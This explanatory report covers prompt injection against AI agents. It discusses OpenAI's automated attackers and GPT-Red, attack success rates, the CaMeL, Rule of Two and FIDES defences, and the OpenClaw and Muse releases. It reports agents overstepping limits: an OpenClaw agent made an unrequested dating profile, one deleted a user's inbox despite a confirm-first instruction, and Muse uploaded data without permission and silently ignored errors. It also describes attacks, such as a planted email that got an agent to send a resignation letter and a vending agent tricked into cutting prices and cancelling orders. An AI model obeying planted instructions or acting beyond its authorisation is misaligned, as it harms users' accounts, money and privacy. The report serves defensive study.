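The attacker writes a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent on that instruction and returns a record of everything the agent did, including its reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. The attacker can revise and retest the instruction several times before settling on a final version. If that version works, training reinforces the behavior that produced it. OpenAI chose this method because a realistic attack can take many steps, and the attacker learns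 only at the end whether it succeeded.

In one test, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, took its instructions as genuine, and sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI designs its agents to ask before sending an email, but it did not explain whether the attack got round this safeguard or the test left it out.

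When the attacker finds something that works, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. It also uses the records of those attacks to improve its monitors and the agent's standing instructions. Then it releases the new version and repeats the process. It can also add techniques it sees real attackers using. OpenAI had already released one retrained model to every Atlas user when it described the process, but it didn't say how often the attacker succeeded before or after the retraining.

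In the same post, OpenAI said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It compared the problem to scams and social engineering, expected attackers to keep adapting, and said that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". In other words, OpenAI can make attacks less likely to work but can't promise that every attack will fail. Its stated goal is for users to trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Such a colleague is occasionally fooled, so the goal is to make failures rare rather than eliminate them.

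Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, doubted that this cycle was enough. He said automated attack-hunting can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Fortune).

### The argument that it is permanent

A language model receives its instructions and strangers' text in a single stream. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

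The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made the same point in December 2025 by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form, such as in the name field, and the database runs it. Programmers largely know how to prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text is never treated as a command. The centre warned that language models have no equivalent separation, so prompt injection may never be preventable in the same way.

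Developers can put markers around an email and train a model to distrust instructions between them. But the model interprets the markers and the email by the same process, so training makes it less likely to obey a hostile instruction but can't guarantee that it won't. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, broke most of the defences it tested.

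A useful agent also can't ignore everything strangers write. A user who asks an agent to handle the invitations in their inbox wants it to follow instructions in an invitation, such as to reply by Friday on the attached form. Distinguishing these instructions from hostile ones requires judging what the user would want, and a model could get this wrong even if it could identify the source of every sentence.

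Finally, attackers can try again. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has long argued that a 99% success rate is a failing grade for a security defence, because attackers will look for the other 1%. VentureBeat reported on a test in which a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, however, none of 200 attempts on the same model succeeded.

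This argument justifies OpenAI's concession, because no known way of training a model guarantees that it will resist prompt injection. But the argument doesn't set a minimum for how often attacks succeed, so successful attacks could still become much rarer. It also concerns only what the model can be tricked into attempting. Defences such as CaMeL limit what a deceived agent can do, without relying on the model to recognise the trick.

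### How low the rate has gone

Until June 2026, OpenAI tested attacks that arrive through connected apps separately from attacks that arrive through search and other software tools. The table shows the share of known attacks that each model resisted, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Model | Connected apps | Search and other tools |
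|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |

OpenAI used stronger attacks in the second test, which explains part of the gap and perhaps all of it. The results therefore don't show that connected apps are the safer route.

A perfect score against known attacks is also weak evidence that an agent will resist new ones, and OpenAI soon had a much better way to generate new attacks. GPT-Red, the successor to the attacker that wrote the resignation email, trains alongside a group of defending models. It earns a reward for making a defender fail, while the defenders earn one for resisting and still finishing their work. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026) describes the training as comparable in scale to some of OpenAI's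 largest reinforcement learning runs.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares how well GPT-Red and human testers attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. The humans succeeded in 13% of them and GPT-Red in 84%. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, on its own replica of a published test. Still, judging GPT-5.1 by the human results alone would have underestimated its weakness by a factor of about six.

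GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a close simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. An outside attacker could practise similarly by subscribing to an agent and sending hostile emails to their own inbox, though they would probably find fewer attacks without GPT-Red's training.

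OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In August 2026 it added new results, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) summarised. Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when a user typed the attack into the chat, but 3.77% of the time when the attack was hidden in material that the agent read through a tool. The cheaper Terra and Luna models failed 3.32% and 2.94% of the time on hidden attacks. Hidden instructions are the greater concern for account access, because a stranger can plant them. Sol had a perfect score on connected apps in June, but not against this attacker.

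GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of hidden attacks, up from Sol's 96.23%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also reports "substantial improvements" for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna. It has dropped its older tests for connected apps and for search and other tools because, it says, recent models score close to the maximum on them. As a result, its main prompt injection results no longer show whether the remaining failures come through email or the web.

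An outside test found a smaller improvement. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 selected attacks from its public contests in early 2026. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra, an improvement by a factor of about three. The two tests count failures differently, but converting Gray Swan's figures to a rate per attempt raises the factor only to about 3.5, on the rough assumption that attempts are independent.

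The gap between 18 and three most likely exists because OpenAI trained Astra to resist GPT-Red's kind of attack and then tested it with the same kind. The training also helped against other people's attacks, which is good evidence that it teaches something general, but it helped much less than OpenAI's own figure suggests. As in Anthropic's latest test, the attacks were older than the model, so a current attacker might do better.

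Since 2025, OpenAI has also tested confirmations under harder conditions, in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, lookalike files and complicated permissions. Even with its normal policy on when to ask the user, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant cases, against 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause trouble, so the rate in everyday use should be lower. But the results make ChatGPT agent's 100.0% score for asking before financial transactions less reassuring.

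### Phishing is unsolved too

Phishing and card fraud remain unsolved, but almost everyone uses email, and people still enter card numbers on unfamiliar websites. Protections make these risks bearable even though people can still be fooled. Spam filters catch most fraudulent messages, a second login step makes a stolen password less useful, and banks look for odd payments. US law limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. An agent that is occasionally fooled could also be acceptable, as long as spending limits, confirmations and refunds kept the losses small.

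Agents also have some advantages over people here. An agent doesn't get tired or panic when a message says its account will close in an hour. Its developer can see attacks across many users and fix every copy, as OpenAI did when it sent a retrained model to all Atlas users, which no company has managed to do with its employees. On this view, a permanent weakness is an ordinary consumer risk if it rarely causes harm and losses are capped, like the risk of fraud that people accept when they shop online.

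This argument shows that a product can be usable even if it is open to an unsolvable attack. But it depends on the losses being contained, and with agents they often aren't yet.

A hijacked agent can do harm faster than a phishing attack. Someone who falls for a phishing email typically gives away a password, and the thief then has to log in from an unfamiliar device, which the bank or email provider may notice. The agent is already logged in, so it can search the inbox, copy documents and send messages while the user is briefly away. OpenAI reported that its automated attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

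A developer can repair every copy of an agent at once, but until then all the copies share the same weakness. OpenAI took only a day to update Operator's monitor, but an attacker can send a million emails in much less time. OpenAI also had the advantage that its own testers had found the attacks. In a real attack, the developer can't start on a repair until somebody notices.

Users may find it difficult to notice that an agent has been hijacked. Much of the protection against card fraud starts when a cardholder sees a strange payment on a statement, but most users of an agent see only its final reply. He and Zharmagambetov (2026) report on a public contest in which attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in that reply. A user who receives a normal summary of the week's mail has no reason to check whether the agent forwarded some of it.

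Finally, users have no established way to get a refund when an agent is hijacked. Visa's remarks about consent cast doubt on whether card protection covers an agent's purchases. Banks bear much of the cost of card fraud, so they have a strong reason to detect it, but no comparable rule makes an agent's developer pay for a hijacking. A refund also can't undo the loss of privacy if the agent sends a user's tax return to a stranger.

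The comparison therefore works best for an agent that buys things with a credit card under a low spending limit, and worst for one with full access to an inbox, even though many people most want help with email.

### Advice against AI browsers

In December 2025, Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies on technology, told them to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future. It warned that the browsers' default settings favored convenience over security and could send sensitive data to the developer's servers, and that hostile web pages could manipulate the agents. It also worried that employees would have an agent complete their compulsory security training.

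Gartner was advising companies, which can lose a great deal from one leak and may gain little from saving an employee a few minutes. An individual with less to lose could reasonably decide otherwise, though the experts who had ordinary users in mind were also wary. When Atlas came out, Willison wrote that he wouldn't trust any such browser until security researchers had attacked it thoroughly. Eriksen told Nolan it was reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense for everyday users "right now".

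The National Cyber Security Centre advised developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. It did not tell people to avoid agents, but it suggested that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is still too high.

Gartner sells most of its research to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has changed its mind. It called for a block "for now", and one of the browsers it meant, Atlas, has since closed. The fall in attack rates weakens one of its objections but doesn't address the data that leaves the company. Some newer advice focuses on restricting agents. In August 2026, TechRepublic recommended giving an agent only the access its task requires and keeping human approval for payments, use of passwords, data exports and destructive actions. Keeping human approval for these actions is hard to reconcile with the move to automatic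 approval.

In December 2025, OpenAI advised users to keep the agent logged out where possible, read its confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". In September 2026, it launched dots, always-on agents that it describes as "built to handle everything".

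## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived agent can do

Anthropic and OpenAI put most of their effort into making a model harder to fool. Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, assume that attackers will fool it anyway. Their 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* describes CaMeL (from "capabilities for machine learning"), software that surrounds a model and limits what it can do if deceived. CaMeL is the strongest answer to the claim that nobody should trust a model with accounts if strangers can fool it, because the model that reads strangers' text never chooses an action.

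Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI. He is usually critical of proposed defences, though he admits he likes this one partly because it builds on his own work.

### Two models and an interpreter

An ordinary agent reads an email before deciding what to do next, so the email can influence the decision. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models, and CaMeL adds two more parts.

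The first model, the planner, receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes the whole plan as a short computer program before any email is opened, and it never receives the emails' contents.

The second model is quarantined. It reads emails and documents but can't call any tools. The program sends it narrow questions and accepts answers only in a set format, such as an email address.

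An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It tags every piece of data with its source and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Anything derived from tagged data inherits its tags, so an address extracted from an email is still marked as coming from that email.

Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a few lines of code that check the tags and allow or refuse the action. A refusal can become a request for the user's approval. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the policy can safely take into account where a detail came from, because text in an email can't change the policy's rules.

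### Bob's document

Suppose a user says, "Send Bob the document he asked for, to the address in his email." Bob wants the draft budget, but an attacker has tampered with his email. The planner, which hasn't seen the email, writes something like this:

```
email    = latest email from Bob
name     = quarantined model: which document does he want?
address  = quarantined model: which address should it go to?
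document = fetch the file called name
send document to address
```

In the simplest attack, the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only supply a file name and an address. The program has no line that forwards the inbox, and the planner can't add one because it never reads the instruction. Rewording the email wouldn't change this, so the protection also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

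A cleverer attacker replaces Bob's address with their own, and the program runs as planned but with the wrong address. Willison's original design would have sent the document to the attacker, a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an email, and a sensible policy allows sending only to people the user already trusts. The attacker isn't one of them, so CaMeL stops and can ask the user.

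The attacker could also leave the address alone and change "draft budget" to "salary list". According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's tags protect against altered file names as well as altered addresses, but this protection depends on the policy. If the policy checks only that Bob is a trusted contact, he gets the salary list. If it also checks who may read the file, CaMeL stops unless Bob already has access.

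Some harm remains possible under any of these policies. If a thief has taken over Bob's real mailbox, the address is correct and the budget goes to the thief. If the user approves the substituted address without looking closely, the attacker gets the document. A planted instruction can also distort text that the quarantined model writes. A summary of Bob's email could be false, or it could repeat the attacker's instruction to the user, who might carry it out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests scanning the agent's replies for such text, but this would again rely on a detector that can miss some cases.

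### How many tasks it still completes

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and bank accounts, and 629 cases that combine such tasks with planted attacks. An early version of their paper reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. The latest version reports 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, so an agent with CaMeL fails to complete about one in 12 of the tasks it would otherwise finish.

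CaMeL also needs more computation. The median AgentDojo task takes 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output with it, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Tallam and Miller estimate that a task in which the quarantined model examines ten emails could take over ten seconds, but they based this on the speed of GPT-4, which is now an old model.

Later tests confirm that CaMeL is secure but find it much less useful. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 tasks for the chat service Slack. It completed 13 to 17 tasks with its policies switched off and 4 to 6 with the policies on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with policies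 on but completed far fewer tasks. With policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model.

Strict policies therefore seem to cause more of the loss than the division into two models. All three tests come from researchers proposing a rival system, who had little reason to tune CaMeL's policies. An automated benchmark may also have nobody to answer an approval request, so a task that a real user would have finished with one click can count as a failure. The 77% is probably closer to what CaMeL can do with carefully fitted policies, and the lower figures are probably closer to what it does when people use it without adjusting them.

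*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares CaMeL with other defences on newly generated attacks. Without a defence, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL cut this to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, cut it to 7.5%, and the agent completed 90%. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have let through one attack and PromptArmor three. On these results, most people would choose PromptArmor.

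CaMeL's advantage should grow when attackers adapt, because they can search for wording that gets past a filter but can't use wording to change a program that is already written. There is still little direct evidence for this. Narisetty (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found results consistent with fixed rules outside the model being harder to attack than detectors, but did not consider the point established.

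### When the trade is worth it

In the invented example from the start of the report, a user gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year, saves a minute on each, and expects to lose $2 a year to attacks. If CaMeL completes seven fewer tasks in every hundred, the user saves 70 fewer minutes a year. Even if it prevented every attack, it would be worth using only for someone who values an hour of their time at less than about $1.70.

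If attackers planted a hundred times as much hostile content, the expected loss would be $200, and CaMeL would be worth using for anyone who values an hour at less than about $170. If CaMeL stopped the agent from completing half of all tasks, as the Slack results suggest, that limit would drop to $24 an hour.

This calculation leaves out the best argument for CaMeL, which is that even an attack that fools every copy of an agent at once can't add a step to anyone's plan. A mistake in a shared policy would still affect everyone, but a programmer can look for mistakes by reading the policy, which nobody can do with a model.

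### Requests that don't fit a plan

CaMeL works best when the user's request specifies what the agent has to do, as in "Send Bob the document." A request like "deal with my invitations" is harder because the planner has to write the program before the agent reads the invitations, and one may need a reply while another needs a form or a payment.

One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes how CaMeL's planner handled this by writing a loop that could call any tool the file asked for. The loop gave control back to whoever wrote the file, and two attacks succeeded when CaMeL's policies were off. Debenedetti and colleagues treat a similar case, in which a document tells the agent what to pay, as outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent, though many people would want an agent to handle their bills this way.

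Zhou and colleagues try to restore some flexibility by letting the agent look at a result and then write a new program. A checker rejects any program that would break the original policy. They report that their system completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes another system that checks programs this way, with a single model in the usual loop. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack but one, in which the agent booked the right hotel and then quoted a planted review recommending a different one.

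CaMeL is harder to apply to browsers. A policy can check the recipient of a command to send an email, because that command always means the same thing, but a click might open a menu or delete an account, depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots. The planner writes branches in advance for what might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

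An attacker still couldn't add steps to these plans but could influence which branch the agent took. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement to get the agent to click it and land on the attacker's site. They had left out data policies, which are difficult to write for clicks. They tried cross-checks instead, and designed attacks to defeat them. CaMeL therefore suits an authorised connection to Gmail much better than an extension that clicks in the user's browser.

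### Mistakes in the user's own request

CaMeL treats everything the user types as trusted. If the user pastes in website text that contains a planted instruction, the planner handles that instruction as if it were the user's own.

Vague requests are probably a more common problem. If a user asks for a tidier calendar, the planner might write a program that cancels the wrong meeting. Every part of that program comes from a trusted source, so the tags give no warning. A policy could require approval for all cancellations, but it would interrupt the user even when the plan was right. In the invented example, plain mistakes cause far larger losses than attacks, and CaMeL mainly reduces the losses from attacks.

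### Who writes the policies?

Someone has to decide which data may flow into which action for every tool the agent can use. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools would have duplicated and inconsistent rules. Willison wrote that he has trouble thinking through such policies despite two decades in application security, and he was nervous about asking ordinary users to do it. He hoped for well-chosen defaults, which would leave most of the work to developers.

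Developers can't write policies that anticipate every legitimate action, though. The first time a user emails a plumber, the plumber's address is as unfamiliar to the system as an attacker's. The system then has to block a legitimate email or ask the user to approve it, and people who get many such requests tend to approve them.

CaMeL could at least make approval requests more informative, since the interpreter tracks where each detail came from. "Send the draft budget to an address found in an email, which isn't in your contacts?" is easier to judge than "Send this email?" Tallam and Miller also propose asking less often, by letting low-risk reading go ahead, using a light confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and saving the strictest checks for payments and outgoing messages.

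### Simpler ways to impose limits

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), which Debenedetti also worked on, treats CaMeL as one of six ways to build a restricted agent. All six follow the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

The most restrictive pattern lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions and never shows it the results. This would suit a shop's chatbot that finds a customer's last order. In another pattern, a separate model examines each file and can answer only a simple question, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause a wrong answer about itself but can't affect how the agent handles the others. A third pattern fixes the list of actions in advance. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to the boss,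 a planted calendar entry can't change the recipient but can rewrite the message. CaMeL's pattern, in which the model writes a program, allows more varied tasks but has the same weakness. The remaining two patterns are Willison's pair of models and a design that deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer, in case the request contains an attack.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, but the consumer products in this report mostly aim to do as many jobs as possible.

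Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a quicker test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies has all three properties, so a single spam message could make it send private mail to a stranger. A developer could limit it to messages from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or require approval before it emails new recipients. OpenAI restricts the third property in another way, by limiting its dots to reading while they work in the background.

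The Rule of Two is much easier to apply than CaMeL because it needs no special interpreter. It is also cruder, because it is based on what the whole agent can do, while CaMeL can allow one email and block the next depending on where the address came from. Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person or some other reliable check supervises it, and for now it prefers human approval and conventional software to a supervising model. Anthropic, by contrast, has made its classifier the default. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly and that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

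### Tracking data in working products

Microsoft has begun to deploy a related design called FIDES. It announced an experimental version for Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026). FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before each action. Unlike CaMeL, it doesn't require a complete plan in advance, so the main model can choose each step as it goes. After the model reads something untrusted, though, it may lose access to certain tools. By default, FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a quarantined one.

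Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Each message is labelled with a list of who may read it, which is Alex and Priya for her message and Alex and Marco for his. A reply based on both messages may go only to people on both lists. Only Alex is on both, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco without approval.

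This gives some protection to the people who write to a user, whom approval requests and attack detection mostly don't protect. It wouldn't stop Alex's agent from sending Priya's message to a technology company for processing. CaMeL could help with that, because the quarantined model's task is simpler than the planner's, so the model might be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that runs the planner would then never see the mail.

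These protections can fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL but no data policies. They asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the details to an outsider. The coordinating agent included the summary, with that instruction, in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planner added a step to send the email.

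Such failures were rare in their wider tests. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% when the agents passed untrusted data through a separate channel that preserved its tags. The separate channel reduced the number of tasks completed, but only modestly for the strongest models.

FIDES has a similar weakness if a developer forgets to label a source, because it treats unlabelled data as trusted and public. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead, which would be safer but block more legitimate work. FIDES can also be too restrictive, since one untrusted message normally marks everything the agent does for the rest of the task as untrusted.

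## OpenClaw and Meta's Muse: broad release to the public

OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone can download for free, spread in early 2026 without a limited rollout or strict policies like CaMeL's. In September Meta released Muse, which Reuters says it modelled on OpenClaw. Muse has far more safeguards, but Meta didn't cap the number of users. One argument for releasing it so widely is that people would otherwise use something like OpenClaw.

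### An agent nobody could restrict

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw in November 2025, under another name. It runs on the user's own computer, sends its requests to an outside model such as Claude or GPT, and takes instructions through a messaging app such as Signal or Telegram. By 2 March 2026, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it had 247,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) and people had made 47,700 copies of its code. These figures measure interest rather than use, but they are large for software just over three months old.

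Because OpenClaw is open source, anyone can run it, change it or build a service on it, as the Chinese company Tencent did. Steinberger couldn't have limited it to 1,000 testers or forced every user to install a fix for a serious flaw.

OpenClaw needs broad permissions to be of much use, and people connected it to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. Security researchers warned that a badly configured installation, or one that strangers could reach over the internet, put all those accounts at risk. Other people's mistakes could also affect a careful owner. On 31 January 2026, 404 Media reported that an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

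Another problem was OpenClaw's add-ons, called "skills", which are folders of instructions for new tasks that users can download from strangers. In January, Cisco's AI security team tested one and found that it sent data to outsiders and carried out prompt injection without the user noticing. Cisco said the site that distributed skills did too little to keep out malicious ones. An agent is meant to follow the instructions in a skill its user has installed, whereas the sender of a hostile email has to trick the agent into following theirs.

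OpenClaw could also go beyond what its user had asked for when no attacker was involved. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his agent to explore what it could do and to connect to sites for agents. He later found that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches, which he hadn't explicitly asked it to do. He said the profile didn't reflect him authentically. On the same dating site, AFP found a profile that used photos of a Malaysian model without her consent, so the harm extended to people who had never installed the agent.

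One of OpenClaw's maintainers, who goes by Shadow, warned that if you can't use a command line, it is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". The warning didn't restrict who could use it. In March, China restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing concerns that included data leaks and unauthorised deletion.

Version 2.0, released on 30 August, made OpenClaw faster to install and easier to use. The Register's review found that it still stored passwords and other secrets unencrypted and didn't automatically turn on the sandbox, a sealed-off area for running untrusted code. OpenClaw had been hard to install, which restricted who used it, as a crude limited rollout would. The new version weakened that restriction before protections for less technical users were in place.

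### The deleted inbox

OpenClaw's best-known failure happened to someone who studies such failures for a living. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta's AI lab, posted that her agent had deleted her entire inbox. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), she had told it to confirm with her before taking any action. (Accounts differ on what she lost: Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes the deletion of files from her Mac.)

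The Blaze (2026) reports that the inbox was bigger than the agent could handle, which suggests why the instruction failed. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job exceeds that limit, agent software often replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. If the summary kept the goal of clearing out the inbox but left out the condition that the agent must ask first, the model would have no record of that condition and would carry on deleting.

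If that is what happened, a cautious trial would have misled the user. A test inbox of 50 messages would never have filled the agent's context window, so the agent would have asked every time, and the user would reasonably have concluded that it always asks.

The underlying mistake was to leave the rule in the conversation, where only the model could apply it. Gmail enforces its permission levels outside the model, so an agent with read-only access can't delete a message even if it forgets an instruction not to. A confirmation request is similarly dependable only if separate software blocks the deletion until the user approves it. Yue's case is a single incident and can't show how often agents forget such instructions. But it suggests that telling ordinary users to give careful instructions won't protect them, since an expert who did so lost her inbox.

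### Muse's delay and its closed test

Meta had planned to release Muse in April 2026. Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company held it back to make it more secure, according to Arab News' version of the story. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported in June that Meta was hiring three founders of Virtue AI, which makes security tools for AI, and other members of their team.

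Muse also had a limited rollout, but apparently a brief one. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar*, described a closed test, with a waitlist and invitation codes, that had only recently moved beyond Meta's own staff. The article appeared in the early hours of 8 September, and Meta released Muse to adults across the United States later that day. Most of what Meta knew about Muse's behaviour at launch therefore probably came from its own employees.

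Meta still limited the release by country and age, but not by price, whereas OpenAI at first limited Operator by price. Muse has a free tier, which Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said should be enough for the vast majority of users. Heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month.

### How Muse's safeguards work

Suppose a user asks Muse to get a refund for a broken kettle. Muse works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that belongs to that user alone. It finds the receipt in the user's email and opens the shop's website in its own browser. When the site asks for a password, a secure store supplies it without showing it to the model. Muse then drafts a message to the shop, but it can't send the message itself. A separate agent, Sentinel, decides whether to allow the message, block it or ask the user. Sentinel runs on the same machine, but Meta has isolated it from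 Muse.

The virtual machine keeps one user's agent away from everyone else's. Unlike OpenClaw, Muse also doesn't have to run on the computer where its owner keeps personal files. But the virtual machine can't protect accounts the user has connected to Muse. If Muse has permission to manage an inbox, it can make the same mistakes there from the cloud as it could from a laptop.

Sentinel addresses that danger more directly. According to SiliconANGLE, it monitors everything leaving the machine and checks for an existing policy that authorises it. The user's permissions therefore apply outside Muse's conversation, so Muse can't lose them when the conversation gets too long for it to hold, as Yue's agent apparently did. A user can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios.

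This is closer to CaMeL's approach than to training a model to resist tricks, because it assumes that Muse will sometimes attempt the wrong action. But CaMeL also tracks where each detail came from. Meta says Sentinel checks actions against the user's permissions, which may not catch a bad action of a permitted kind. For example, a user might let Muse write to the shop about the kettle. If a planted instruction got Muse to include the user's home address and travel dates, the message would still go to an approved recipient about an approved subject.

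Once a user connects an inbox, Muse has all three properties that Meta's Rule of Two warns against combining without reliable supervision. This is true even if the user lets Muse read email but not send it, because Muse can still pass information to a website through its browser. The supervision therefore has to come from Sentinel and the user.

Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that the user must approve every purchase. Muse also asks before sending an email, but the user can let it do tasks other than purchases without asking each time. Axios reports that Meta's executives worried that users would approve requests reflexively, the same problem that led Anthropic to adopt automatic approval. Meta's usual examples of actions that need approval are sending and buying. Deleting, the action that went wrong for Yue, isn't among them, though it may also count as sensitive.

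Muse also has two smaller protections against problems described earlier in this report. Meta says that Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected inbox, which would make it harder for an attacker to use email to get into other accounts. This protection would be strong if separate software removes those messages before Muse reads them, but weaker if Muse has only learned to skip them. Purchases can also come with no-fee returns and cover for lost or damaged items when Muse pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that gives the agent a one-time card. This helps if the agent buys the wrong item, but not if it leaks private information such as a medical letter.

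Muse also keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do, and the user can watch or take over while it browses. A record can't prevent mistakes, but it lets the user find those that the agent's reply leaves out.

Some of the defaults are less cautious. In the UK version, Muse automatically connects to a user's Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts if they share a Meta account centre. The setting that lets Meta use interactions to improve its AI is on unless the user turns it off, though Meta says it removes details such as names and phone numbers.

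Shah said in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* that because Muse can write software, "it isn't really limited in what it can do". If a service offers a public way for programs to connect, Muse can set up the connection itself. This is useful, but it means Meta can't write and test rules in advance for every service Muse will use.

### The "minimum bar"

In the week of the launch, Reuters saw internal posts from Meta employees who were testing Muse. One used it to arrange travel for a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia and called it "the third participant". Others described problems. Muse uploaded sensitive information without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, which carried an earlier version of the Reuters story. When one employee asked it to watch for tickets, it stopped refreshing the page after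 about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, kept getting logged out.

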